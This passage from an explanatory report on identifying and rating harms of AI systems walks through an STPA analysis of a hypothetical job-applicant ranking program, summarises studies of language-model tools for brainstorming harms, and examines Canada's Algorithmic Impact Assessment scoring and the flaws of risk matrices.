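| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's product team | The ranking program | Defines a good applicant; chooses the data; corrects the model | Test results and complaints from employers |
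| Employer's hiring manager | Recruiters | Sets deadlines; sets the length of the shortlist | Time taken to fill each job; performance of new staff |
| Ranking program | The order in which recruiters read | Ranks the applications | Later hiring decisions, if the provider retrains the model on them |
| Recruiters | Applications | Invite people to interview; reject them | Interviews with the people they invited |

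The table shows that almost all the feedback concerns applicants who ranked high, so mistakes about low-ranked applicants go unnoticed. Retraining would make this worse because the model would learn from decisions that its own ranking had influenced.

In the third step, the analyst asks whether each control action could lead to a hazard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* lists four situations to check: someone fails to take the action, takes it in a way that causes a hazard, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it for too long. Here are two of the eight control actions.

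| Control action | Not taken | Taken, and causes a hazard | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter rejects an applicant | The applicant hears nothing and lets another offer lapse while she waits | The recruiter rejects a qualified applicant without reading her application | The recruiter sends rejections before anyone has checked the low ranks | The rejection also blocks her from applying again for two years |
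| Provider corrects the model | The provider leaves a known penalty for age in place | The provider removes graduation dates, and the model estimates age from career length | The correction arrives after the spring hiring round | The provider checks the results for a month and then stops |

A table covering all eight actions would have 32 cells. Some will be empty, and some will require the analyst to return to the previous step. For example, neither H1 nor H2 covers the applicant who waits for an answer, so the analyst must drop her case or add a hazard for people left without a decision. Adding one seems right, because someone can lose a job when an offer lapses.

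The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could come about. For example, the recruiter may reject a qualified applicant without reading the application because she believes a low score means the applicant can't do the job, when it means only that the applicant doesn't resemble past hires. Her manager may want a shortlist from 200 applications in two days. She may have rejected hundreds of low-ranked people before and never heard of a mistake, because nobody checks for them. Or the provider may have told the employer that the ranking is 95% accurate, which is true only on average.

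These scenarios involve no malfunction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still lead to hazards.

Design requirements then follow from the scenarios:

- The screen must state what the score measures and must not describe low-ranked applicants as unsuitable.
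- For each vacancy, a recruiter must read 20 low-ranked applications, picked at random, without seeing their scores.
- The program must not send any rejections until the recruiter has finished.
- The employer must tell the provider how many of those 20 deserved an interview, broken down by age group.
- The provider must report how often the program misses qualified applicants in each age group, as well as its average accuracy.

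Each requirement can be traced back through a scenario and an unsafe action to a hazard and a loss, so a manager who wants to delete a requirement can see what it was for. However, none of the requirements removes the two-day deadline, which only the employer can change. The provider can at most say how long the checking will take.

A requirement is of little use unless someone can check whether the system meets it. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) pairs each requirement with a way to verify it. One example is an AI system that explains its decisions wrongly. A possible cause is that developers generated the explanations from unsuitable data, so one requirement is to confirm that the data used to evaluate explanations resembles what the system receives in use. Testers verify this through black-box testing, in which they look at the system's inputs and outputs without examining its code.

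### What hazard analysis has found in AI systems

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial of both FMEA and STPA on programs that generate images from text. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop, evaluate or manage these programs, to learn how they are made and used. They ran each method on three parts of the process: preparing the training data, combining the image model with other models such as filters, and an artist's use of the finished program. Each of the six analyses took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours.

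For data preparation, FMEA produced 22 possible failures, 12 of them with clear social or ethical implications, and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. Some were well known, such as filters that let sexual images through, but others were new as far as the researchers knew. For example, a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove recently coined English words, which often come from marginalised groups. Artists from those groups could then end up with a program that can't interpret their words. Both methods found this filter problem, but STPA also found problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its requirements to the product team too late to use.

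The counts don't mean much, because they depend on how an analyst splits or merges problems. Rismani and colleagues compared their results with the existing literature, but not with what the same people would have found in 12 hours of ordinary discussion. They call the work a proof of concept and say that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They did show that methods built for aircraft and factories can uncover social harms without any changes, even when the analyst knows little about the model.

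More recently, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applied the method to a published plan for supervising an AI agent inside an AI company. It identified causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss, but all six losses it listed were losses to the company. It also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. Knowing from the start about the defects they found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

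That is a striking return on a small effort, but it is Google's own estimate of what would have happened, and the incidents were service failures. The company evidently believed the estimate. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone, 2024) describes how the teams that keep its services running adopted STPA and the theory behind it, which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, says that using the method at the design stage has prevented major incidents and, in one case, saved months of rework. Falzone and Klein are both Google insiders describing a method they promote. Their experience is a good reason to expect STPA to find faults in complicated software, but a much weaker reason to expect it to find discrimination.

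*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on hiring. Its method adapts preliminary hazard analysis, which is simpler than STPA but related to it. Analysts go through a process step by step, list what could go wrong, rate each hazard and propose a remedy. The researchers first tried the method on an invented hiring process with an AI ranking, where three analysts found eight hazards, including recruiters relying too heavily on the ranking. They then tried it at two real employers, a machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and a Swiss university school with about 150.

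At each employer, the researchers interviewed human resources staff for two hours, drew a diagram of the hiring process and had the staff correct it. Two analysts then marked hazards on separate printed copies before comparing notes. They ended up with 15 hazards for the manufacturer and 14 for the school. More than half came from only one of the two analysts.

| | Manufacturer | University school |
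|---|---|---|
| Hazards in the final list | 15 | 14 |
| Found by both analysts | 7 | 6 |
| Found by one analyst only | 8 (2 and 6) | 8 (3 and 5) |

Few of the hazards were about AI. Reviewers might favour people with familiar backgrounds, or grow tired and judge the last CVs differently from the first. Managers might write a job description to fit someone they already had in mind. One less obvious AI hazard was that if the school generates interview questions with a language model, candidates who prepare with the same model may have an advantage.

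The staff accepted most of this. The manufacturer's representative thought nothing important was missing. The school's managers rejected one hazard, that nobody was responsible for overseeing the process, because one of them had that responsibility. They also named a risk the analysts had missed, in informal and exceptional cases that never go through the official procedure, which they called the "messy world around these processes". Neither analyst could have found this risk on the diagram, which didn't include those cases.

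Three people gave all the feedback, and one of the two analysts had led the development of the method. The study shows that people who run hiring find the results plausible and useful. It did not cover whether the hazards had harmed any applicants or whether the remedies would make hiring fairer. Because the two analysts disagreed, a team that can do only one round of analysis should have two people do it separately.

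### Testing a prototype

Analysis on paper can suggest that older applicants might do badly, but only a test can measure whether they do. Suppose the provider pays experienced recruiters to read 2,000 past applications and mark which applicants were qualified. It then checks whether the program ranks the qualified applicants above the point where recruiters usually stop reading, and the unqualified ones below it.

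| | Aged 50 or under | Over 50 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Qualified, but ranked too low | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Unqualified, but ranked too high | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Share of qualified applicants missed | 5% | 20% | 8% |

The program is 95% accurate overall and within each age group, yet it misses qualified older applicants four times as often as qualified younger ones. The accuracy figures don't show this difference because three-quarters of the applicants are unqualified, and ranking them low counts as correct. A team that compares only accuracy across age groups could miss the difference, so it has to split the results by type of error as well as by group.

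Small groups make this difficult. If the program misses 20% of 100 qualified older applicants in the test, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%, which is still clearly worse than the younger group's range of 3% to 8%. But if ten of the 100 had long career breaks and the program missed four of them, the true rate for people like them could be anywhere from 17% to 69%. The provider would need to deliberately collect more applications from people with long career breaks.

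The provider also needs to know the applicants' ages, which it can't if it has deleted that data to protect privacy. And it needs reliable answers to score the program against. If it had used the employer's past hiring decisions instead of paying people to read the applications again, a program that copied those decisions, including any prejudice in them, would have scored 100%.

In adversarial testing, people deliberately try to make the system fail. A tester could submit 500 pairs of job applications that differ only in the year of graduation, 1992 or 2012. If the year made no difference, the 1992 version should rank lower in about half of the pairs whose rankings differ. If it ranks lower in 410 of the 500 pairs, something about the date is affecting the rankings. The cause might not be age, because an application with a 1992 degree and only ten years of work contains a long gap that the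 other version doesn't, so the tester also needs pairs with realistic careers. Other testers could play applicants who cheat, for instance by pasting the whole job advertisement into their CV in white text.

This kind of testing is good for finding rare or hidden weaknesses that an ordinary sample would miss. It does not show how common those weaknesses are in real use, and testers tend to try attacks they already know.

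Neither test involves a recruiter with a deadline, so a team also needs a pilot. It can begin by running the program silently, with recruiters working as usual and comparing their choices with the ranking only afterwards. This puts no applicant at a disadvantage, but it can't reveal how recruiters behave once they see the scores, which is where the STPA suggested much of the trouble lies. The next step is a live trial on a few vacancies, with someone reading every application regardless of rank. ARIA, a testing programme run by the US standards agency NIST, has a similar aim. According to CASMI, it goes beyond testing the model and examines what happens when people use a system in realistic settings.

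Pilots are small, so they can miss uncommon harms. When a trial of 300 applicants finds no cases of a harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At 20,000 applicants a year, that would be 200 people harmed.

### Harms that nobody foresaw

All these methods depend on someone thinking to look for a harm. A sceptic could reasonably say that the worst harms will be the ones nobody lists, imagines or tests for, and that a thorough search may make a team overconfident.

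This is partly right, but an "unforeseen" harm is often a familiar one with a new cause. Google recommends STPA for finding "unknown unknowns", and the claim is fair for harms of this kind, because the analyst works backward from a loss and doesn't have to guess the cause in advance. For example, losing a job because of age is an old harm, and the analysis above traced it to a deadline and a misunderstood score. STPA can't help with a loss that nobody has identified. Lists of harms and interviews with affected people are better at finding such losses, which is the main reason to use them before the engineering starts.

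Repeating the analysis with different people helps too, and the overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how many hazards both missed. At the manufacturer, one of Broccia and colleagues' analysts found 9 hazards, and the second found 13, including 7 of the first analyst's 9, or 78%. If the second analyst also found 78% of all the hazards, the total would be about 17, two more than the final list. The same calculation for the school gives 16 or 17, against a list of 14. These estimates are probably too low because they assume that the two analysts searched independently and that every hazard was equally easy to spot. Both analysts worked from one diagram and would tend to overlook the same things. A third analyst with the same diagram would add less than a conversation with someone who works outside the official procedure.

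A team also has to repeat its analysis when the system or its use changes. The ranking program might be safe for office jobs, but a new customer might then use it to hire nurses, and a career break means something different in nursing. The team could not have tested the program for that customer before it had the customer.

Monitoring after release can catch harms that earlier work missed, but only after somebody has suffered them. The results are also easy to misread. Suppose complaints about the program double from 10 to 20 a year while applicants triple from 20,000 to 60,000. The rate of complaints has fallen by a third. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend estimating harm and exposure separately, but they say that their method, which tracks harms somebody has already defined, will not identify new ways in which AI causes harm.

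A team has to collect information without deciding beforehand what to look for if it wants to find harms it hasn't defined. The requirement to read 20 random low-ranked applications per vacancy does this, because it can expose mistakes whatever their cause. If the employer fills 100 jobs a year, its recruiters will read 2,000 such applications, and an error rate of 1% would give them about 20 mistakes to learn from. Reading these applications wouldn't reveal that ten employers with the same program had all rejected the same person, because each employer sees only its own list.

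## Do language models help teams find harms they would miss?

In several experiments, people who used a language model listed more possible harms than people who worked from a written guide or a blank page. It is less clear whether the extra harms were important. Most of these experiments ended once the list was written, so they can't show whether the lists made any product safer.

### Two early tools

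*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), short for "Anticipating Harms of AI", was one of the first of these tools. The user describes a planned system, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, suggests stakeholders. The tool pairs each stakeholder with each way the system could go wrong, such as rejecting someone it should have accepted. For each pairing, it writes an unfinished scenario addressed to "you". In a hiring scenario, the reader might be a qualified applicant whom the system has judged unqualified, and the text ends with "you may be harmed because". GPT-3 and paid online workers then complete the sentence, three times each.

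For the program that ranks job applicants, part of the finished grid might look like this:

| | Ranks a qualified applicant too low | Ranks an unqualified applicant too high |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | She loses a job she could have done | He gets a job he can't do and loses it within months |
| Applicant's family | They lose income they were counting on | They move to a new town for a job that doesn't last |
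| Recruiter | She misses a good candidate and never finds out | Her manager blames her for a bad hire |

The grid makes a team look at combinations it might otherwise skip. One of nine responsible-AI professionals who tried the tool gave the example of software that scans staff messages for toxic language. The harm to an employee whom the software wrongly accuses is easier to think of than the harm from a toxic message it misses.

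Buçinca and colleagues collected 4,113 examples across five scenarios and judged only 7% of them meaningless. All nine professionals found sensible harms that they thought they would have missed. In the hiring scenario, the workers' answers covered an average of 11.1 kinds of harm per stakeholder, GPT-3's covered 10.9, and the two sets combined covered 13.6. The combined set contained twice as many answers, and a second group of workers would probably have added new kinds of harm too, so the increase may not come from using a model.

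Every column in the grid describes a malfunction, so the grid omits harms that occur when the program works well, such as recruiters losing their jobs. The output is also long, averaging 823 examples per scenario (4,113 in total). Reading the examples for one scenario would take nearly 14 hours at a minute each. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may replace the work of thinking up harms with the work of sorting through them.

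*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that runs alongside the software in which developers write prompts (the instructions for a language model). A symbol warns of possible risks, and a side panel shows news reports about incidents that resemble the planned use. A language model then drafts a tree of possible uses, the stakeholders in each use and the harms to each stakeholder. The user can edit, delete or add branches. For a prompt that detects toxic text, the tool sometimes suggested that human resources departments might use the prompt to screen job applicants. One user then realised that such screening could undermine a company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff.

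The researchers tested Farsight on 42 Google employees. Each person first listed the harms of an email summariser without help, then used one of three aids to examine a toxic-text detector, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. The aids were Farsight itself, a simpler version of it without the tree, and a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions about harm with Shelby and colleagues' list of types.

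People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms at the end than at the start, and people who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The number hardly changed for people who had used the written guide. Both tools therefore helped people do better even once they no longer had the tool, but the final exercise came straight after the training, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. Farsight led more people than the simpler version to consider stakeholders who never use the product.

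Seven raters with experience in responsible AI judged the extra harms to be no more likely or severe than the others. But the raters barely agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Ratings this noisy provide little evidence about how the extra harms compare with the others.

### Later experiments with checklists, stories and known biases

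Most tools of this kind serve one person at a time. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, reviewed eight of them, none of which supported a team's discussion. The eight included ExploreGen, which generates uses and risks for a technology, and AI Design, which fills in a draft impact assessment report.

*AI LEGO* divides the job of finding harms between a developer and colleagues without technical training. The developer describes the planned system in a series of blocks, one for each stage of development, such as building the dataset or testing. A product manager and a designer then look for harmful choices in each block. They use a checklist and personas, which are invented stakeholders. GPT-4 writes the personas' reactions to the plan.

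Eighteen practitioners tested AI LEGO in six teams of three. Each person worked on three scenarios with three different aids: a Google Doc containing Microsoft's table of questions about harm, AI LEGO with only the checklist, and AI LEGO with both the checklist and personas. The 12 managers and designers found an average of 5.6 harms with the full version of AI LEGO and 1.9 with the Google Doc. Two of the researchers rated the harms without knowing which aid had been used to find them. They rated harms found with the full version 15% more likely to occur, but no more severe.

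Finding nearly three times as many harms is a large improvement, but the checklist may account for much of it. The written results compare harm counts only for the full version and Google Docs, so the language model's own contribution is unclear. Eight of the 12 gave the personas most of the credit, which is useful feedback but doesn't measure how much the personas helped. The "teams" were also strangers who worked one at a time in separate video calls, so the experiment left out the arguments and corrections of a real meeting.

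Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write stories about a planned healthcare system succeeding and failing in realistic settings. In their study, *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, first released in October 2025, some participants read these stories before thinking up benefits and harms themselves. More than half of the answers from people who read no stories were about privacy or well-being, while people who read stories gave a broader range of answers.

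Using a model this way leaves more of the thinking to people than a ready-made list does. However, a wider range of answers isn't necessarily better. For example, most of the harm from a device that monitors stress may be to privacy and well-being.

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, started from five known sources of bias: training data that leaves people out, misleading proxies, a poorly chosen model design, test data that doesn't represent the real users, and use in a setting the developers didn't plan for. They combined each with four stakeholders in hiring and four in medical diagnosis, which made 40 scenarios. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 students each judged two scenarios, choosing from a list up to two harms to the stakeholder. GPT-4 answered the same questions for all 40 scenarios.

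Seventy-two percent of respondents said that an applicant would lose an opportunity if unsuitable test data hid a hiring system's faults. Such an answer is useful early on because it connects a harm to a decision the team can still change, in this case the choice of test data.

ECHO shows very little about language models, though. Tantalaki and colleagues did not compare it with any other method, and they pooled GPT-4's answers with the students'. Each scenario had about 16 responses, so GPT-4's vote could rarely change the result. The list of harms that the students and GPT-4 chose from also left out harms to society as a whole.

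### A comparison of teams with and without a model

The experiment by Govers and colleagues comes closest to how companies work, because whole teams took part together in a room. They first ran five workshops with a total of 28 people to design the tool. Participants imagined working for the maker of a companion chatbot, which offers emotional support. They listed the chatbot's benefits, risks and mitigations on a shared digital board.

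The first groups asked for an AI that would act as an extra team member, so the researchers built one that posted ideas every five to seven minutes. Later groups found it intrusive, and one participant called it "patronising". The final version, which used GPT-4.1, waited until somebody asked for help. In the early stages it offered hints instead of finished ideas. It could also sort notes by topic and look up real incidents, such as romance fraud involving relationship chatbots.

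Another 54 people then took part in ten evaluation workshops. Six were about the chatbot. Two of those teams used a Futures Wheel, two used empathy maps and two had a free discussion, and one team in each pair had the AI tool. The other four workshops were about a system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate kidneys for transplant. The researchers left free discussion out of these four because it had done clearly worse than the structured methods. They recruited 90 raters online who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week, and five of these raters graded each idea.

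| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

Teams with AI produced 48% more ideas about the chatbot. For the kidney system, the increase was 41% according to the counts, but 22% according to the paper's text. Most of the extra ideas were benefits and mitigations. Teams with AI listed only 20% more risks for the chatbot (about five more per team) and 10% more for the kidney system (about two more per team). For a team looking for harms it has missed, the increases in risks matter more than the totals.

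The raters also found the chatbot risks from AI-assisted teams slightly more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe (3.56 against 3.30). For the kidney system, neither score differed significantly, but the AI-assisted teams' risks were more specific to the system (1.96 against 1.75 out of 3), and the raters expected their mitigations to be a little more effective (3.85 against 3.68 out of 5).

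The chatbot teams with AI help were also less anxious than those without it (1.77 against 2.47 out of 5) and more confident about assessing risks (3.80 against 3.03). For the kidney teams, the differences were not significant. Govers and colleagues count the lower anxiety as an improvement, and it may be one if a team has found workable mitigations. But a company could also easily use such a tool to reassure itself. The chatbot teams with AI were more comfortable recommending the product to a friend, even though they had listed more risks. They had also listed more than twice as many benefits as the teams without it.

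Govers and colleagues attribute the difference between the two systems to AI amplifying the expertise a team already has. Most people know enough about chatbots to recognise a good suggestion and develop it, while few know enough about transplants. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The ten workshops covered ten combinations of system, method and AI help, with one team for each, so a single well-informed team could produce much of a difference. The statistical analysis of quality accounted for the method and the AI help, but not for which team wrote each idea, so it probably overstates how certain the results are.

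Another possible explanation is that the raters, who did not need medical knowledge to qualify, missed the merits of good ideas about kidney allocation. If so, the AI could have helped the kidney teams more than the scores suggest.

The researchers' advice is to use AI sparingly at first and more later:

- While the team collects ideas, people should lead. The model can check facts, and it should offer hints only when the group runs out of ideas, gets stuck on one line of thought or falls silent.
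- While the team sorts its ideas, the model can group them, spot duplicates and point out themes with few entries.
- When the team chooses mitigations, the model can propose specific ones and add a few unusual ideas to start a discussion.

It could also take notes throughout, a job that participants were glad to give up.

This advice is based on what the participants did and preferred, because no workshop compared early help with late help. Late help has its own risk, because teams often turned to the tool when they were running out of time, and one participant said that people then became "less critical of what the tool said".

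### More ideas, but no evidence of safer products

Buçinca and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Tantalaki and colleagues, Govers and colleagues and *AI LEGO* all counted, sorted or graded ideas. None measured a change in a finished product or a reduction in harm. The closest evidence came from the Farsight sessions, where several participants started suggesting remedies unprompted, such as a way to appeal against the toxic-text detector. One said they would reconsider whether the feature was worth developing. But these were comments about an exercise, and nobody had to delay a launch or spend money to act on them.

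A longer list can still be valuable when its average quality stays the same. If one harm in ten is serious, a team that lists 30 harms will have three serious ones, rather than the two it would have with a list of 20. This helps only if the team can pick out the serious harms and has time to deal with them. Farsight's users complained that it gave them no remedies, and some felt anxious or overwhelmed. One warned that people have "an empathy quota", which a long list of unlikely harms could use up.

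A more informative study would test whether a tool helps people predict harms that actually happen. *AI LEGO* could have tested this, because it took its scenarios from real incidents and chose participants who didn't know about them. It measured how many harms participants found and how likely and severe those harms seemed, but not whether participants had found the one that occurred. A company could test this with its own past incidents, although a recent language model may have been trained on reports of any that reached the news.

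These findings also may not hold for current models, which have improved greatly since these studies. Buçinca and colleagues used GPT-3, the AI LEGO and ECHO studies used GPT-4, and Govers and colleagues ran their workshops with GPT-4.1 in June and July 2025. The weak result for the kidney system is the most likely to be out of date, because a newer model could offer better medical suggestions. But that model wouldn't necessarily help a team without medical training tell which suggestions were wrong.

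### Fixation, generic ideas and invented people

People who see a model's suggestions first may stop looking for anything else. One participant in the Govers workshops worried that "maybe we would come with different ideas" without the tool. For the same reason, some of the professionals who tried AHA! wanted teams to do their own thinking first. Buçinca and colleagues recommend it mainly as a second check.

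One reply to this worry is that Farsight's users found more harms on their own after using it, which suggests that they had learned from the tool and not just copied it. A second is that AI-assisted teams in a study by Govers and colleagues had more ideas with no loss of average uniqueness, which the researchers took as a sign of diversity. But their measure of uniqueness was whether an idea was specific to the system, not whether it differed from the team's other ideas. It also doesn't show whether different teams' lists would resemble each other, so ten providers of hiring software that consult the same model may still all miss the same harm.

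A team can reduce this risk with little effort by having people write down their own ideas before anyone opens the tool. This also shows the team what the tool adds. If the provider's staff list 25 harms themselves, then keep six of the 40 more that the model suggests, they can judge whether those six were worth the time spent rejecting the other 34.

Generic output is a more familiar problem. When Wang and colleagues asked people to examine a maths tutor, Farsight showed some of them articles about chatbots giving made-up answers, which they found too general to help. It also suggested that scammers might use the tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. Some participants found this far-fetched, while others said even an unrealistic use helped them think of new ones. In the Govers workshops, the risks the AI suggested were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do, while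 people more often thought of slow effects on society. A team that relied on the AI alone could easily miss those effects, which incident databases also tend to leave out.

Describing the system in more detail should help. A model told only that the system is "an AI hiring tool" will probably write a paragraph about bias, so the team could add, for example, that recruiters have two days to make a shortlist from 200 applications and see only a score. But the team can only describe what it knows, and the analysis of the ranking program showed that much depends on what happens outside the software.

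Personas raise a harder problem because they can be mistaken for consultation with real people. A provider could ask a model to play a 54-year-old applicant, and the response might well include a complaint about the compulsory graduation year. But that complaint would be a guess, like an empathy map made by a team that has not talked to any applicants.

*AI LEGO* presents its personas as a starting point, not a substitute for real stakeholders. Its participants found them especially helpful for unfamiliar subjects, where a team is also least able to notice that a persona is wrong. The provider could show the persona's complaints to older applicants and record which ones they recognised and any others they raised.

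## How are harms rated and weighed against each other?

A team that searches thoroughly may find 40 possible harms but have time to address only ten. Most teams choose by rating how severe and how likely each harm is. Even with these ratings, someone has to decide whose harm counts for more when a change that protects one group would harm another.

### Severity first, then likelihood

One widely used way to rate severity comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The part addressed to companies, which the non-profit organisation Shift publishes with its official commentary in Shift's *Pillar 2*, bases severity on three things:

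- Scale is how grave the harm is for each person. Losing a job because of age is graver than having to type in a CV twice.
- Scope is how many people suffer it.
- Irremediable character is how hard it is to put people back in a position at least as good as before. An employer can reconsider an application while the job is open, but usually not after somebody else has started work.

A harm can be severe on one of these criteria alone. If the program that ranks job applicants revealed one woman's address to a violent former partner, the harm would be severe even though its scope was a single person.

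Many companies multiply severity by likelihood, so a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can get the same score. In its guide to the principles, the United Nations makes severity the main factor and uses likelihood mostly to help decide which potential harms to address first. A company that can't address everything at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. Severity here means how badly people are affected, which is separate from the expected loss to a software project.

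The principles contain no point scale, so two careful teams can reach different answers. The principles also don't specify how many applicants with a minor problem would matter as much as one who loses her job.

### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government does use points to rate risk. Its departments must complete a questionnaire before they use software to make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, from May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The example questions below paraphrase the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

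| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Could criminals want to exploit the system? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Is there a manual alternative if it breaks down? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Has the team checked for variables that stand in for age or another protected characteristic? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision concern employment, health or another listed field? |
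| Impact | 20 | 52 | Can the effects be reversed, and how long could they last? |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Do the training data represent the people the system serves? |

The risk score, as a percentage of the 169 possible points, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and mitigations such as audit trails and appeals. A team that earns at least 80% of these points has 15% taken off its risk score, while one that earns less gets no reduction.

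A single mitigation point can therefore change a project's level. A project with 88 risk points is at 52%, which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to about 75, or 44%, which is Level II. With 61, it gets no reduction and stays at Level III.

The difference matters because the level determines what a department must do. The main requirements in the April 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* were:

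| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person decides | A person decides |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with every refusal | Individual, with every refusal | Individual, with every refusal |
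| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks on completion |
| Approval | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened senior-level accountability and testing, and added more detailed questions about impacts to the questionnaire. The level still determines the type of expert review and how far people must take part in decisions. Some duties apply at every level, including testing, monitoring and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

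### How one hiring system reached Level I

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which maintains the questionnaire, also completed it for its own hiring pilot. It planned to use a program called Knockri to score recorded interviews with about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs. Knockri transcribes each interview and counts how many behaviours from a list the candidate mentions. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the pilot 33 risk points and 37 mitigation points. The 15% reduction lowered the risk score to 28, which is Level I.

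That result depended on a single mitigation point. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, whose maximum scores fit this assessment, allowed up to 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. The pilot therefore needed 36.8 mitigation points (80% of 46) for the reduction, and it had 37. With 36, its risk score would have stayed at 33, or 26% of the maximum, which is Level II. The directive would then have required an expert review, a public notice and an explanation to each rejected candidate.

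At least one of the 37 points is doubtful. The team earned it by saying it would de-identify personal information, which means removing details that show whom the data are about, but the method it gave was to delete the information after five years, or earlier on request. The team also answered "No" when asked whether the system used personal information as input, although elsewhere on the form it described collecting email addresses and voice recordings. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations* also describes an audio interview.

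Most of the risk points had little to do with candidates' lives. Nineteen of the 33 points came from five answers: the algorithm was a trade secret, another organisation had developed the system, it connected to other software, and outsiders had collected both the training data and the input data. The team gave the lowest possible rating, worth one point each, to effects on rights, on equality and privacy, on health, on economic interests and on the environment.

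Its reasoning about economic interests was that the number of job openings stays the same whatever the selection method. That is true for candidates as a group, but the question was about individuals, and the selection method determines which of them gets the job.

The pilot had strong protections. A human resources adviser would review every candidate, and candidates could appeal or choose an in-person interview. Level I may well have been reasonable for a trial of this size, but it would have allowed the software to decide alone. Candidates would get a human review only because the team had planned one.

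The current questionnaire shares some of these weaknesses. Because it adds points across areas, a system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 52 out of 169 (31%) and reach only Level II. A real system would also score points in other areas, but this method is still far from the UN principle that one kind of severity can be enough. Teams must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigations, since the team gets no credit, but for risks it means that a team that hasn't investigated can get a lower risk score than one that has.

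The questionnaire also shows the score changing as the team answers. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of such forms, found this feature in none of the others it examined. People can learn from this which choices raise the risk, but a team one point short of a better rating can also change an answer to get it. Nothing suggests that the Knockri team did so.

Other changes to the form since the Knockri assessment are improvements. Departments used to state what the impact on rights "will likely be" and now state what it "may be", which makes it harder to leave out a severe harm just because it is unlikely. They must now also say which groups would suffer the most significant negative impacts. If they have found that the system works less well for some groups, they must say whether the difference is justified.

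### What is wrong with risk grids

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. A team places each harm in a cell and deals first with those in the red cells, which mark the highest risks. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed mathematically that such grids can mislead their users.

Suppose a team rates likelihood and severity on a grid, with three bands for each, numbered 1 to 3. The likelihood bands are up to 33%, 34% to 66%, and above 66%. The severity bands are up to 33 applicants who lose a job, 34 to 66, and 67 to 100. The team multiplies the two band numbers to get a score.

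| Possible fault in the ranking program | Chance of it this year | Applicants who would lose a job | Expected number | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update makes one type of CV file unreadable | 30% | 60 | 18 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| The upload page loses some applications | 35% | 35 | 12 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| The program treats career breaks as missing data | 65% | 65 | 42 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The last two faults get the same rating, although one is expected to deprive more than three times as many people of a job as the other. Cox calculated that a typical grid can correctly and clearly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, such as under 10%.

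The grid ranks the first two faults in the wrong order. The unreadable files would harm more people, both if the fault occurred and on average, but they get the lower score because 30% falls just below a boundary. A team that followed the UN's advice to put severity first would also reject this order.

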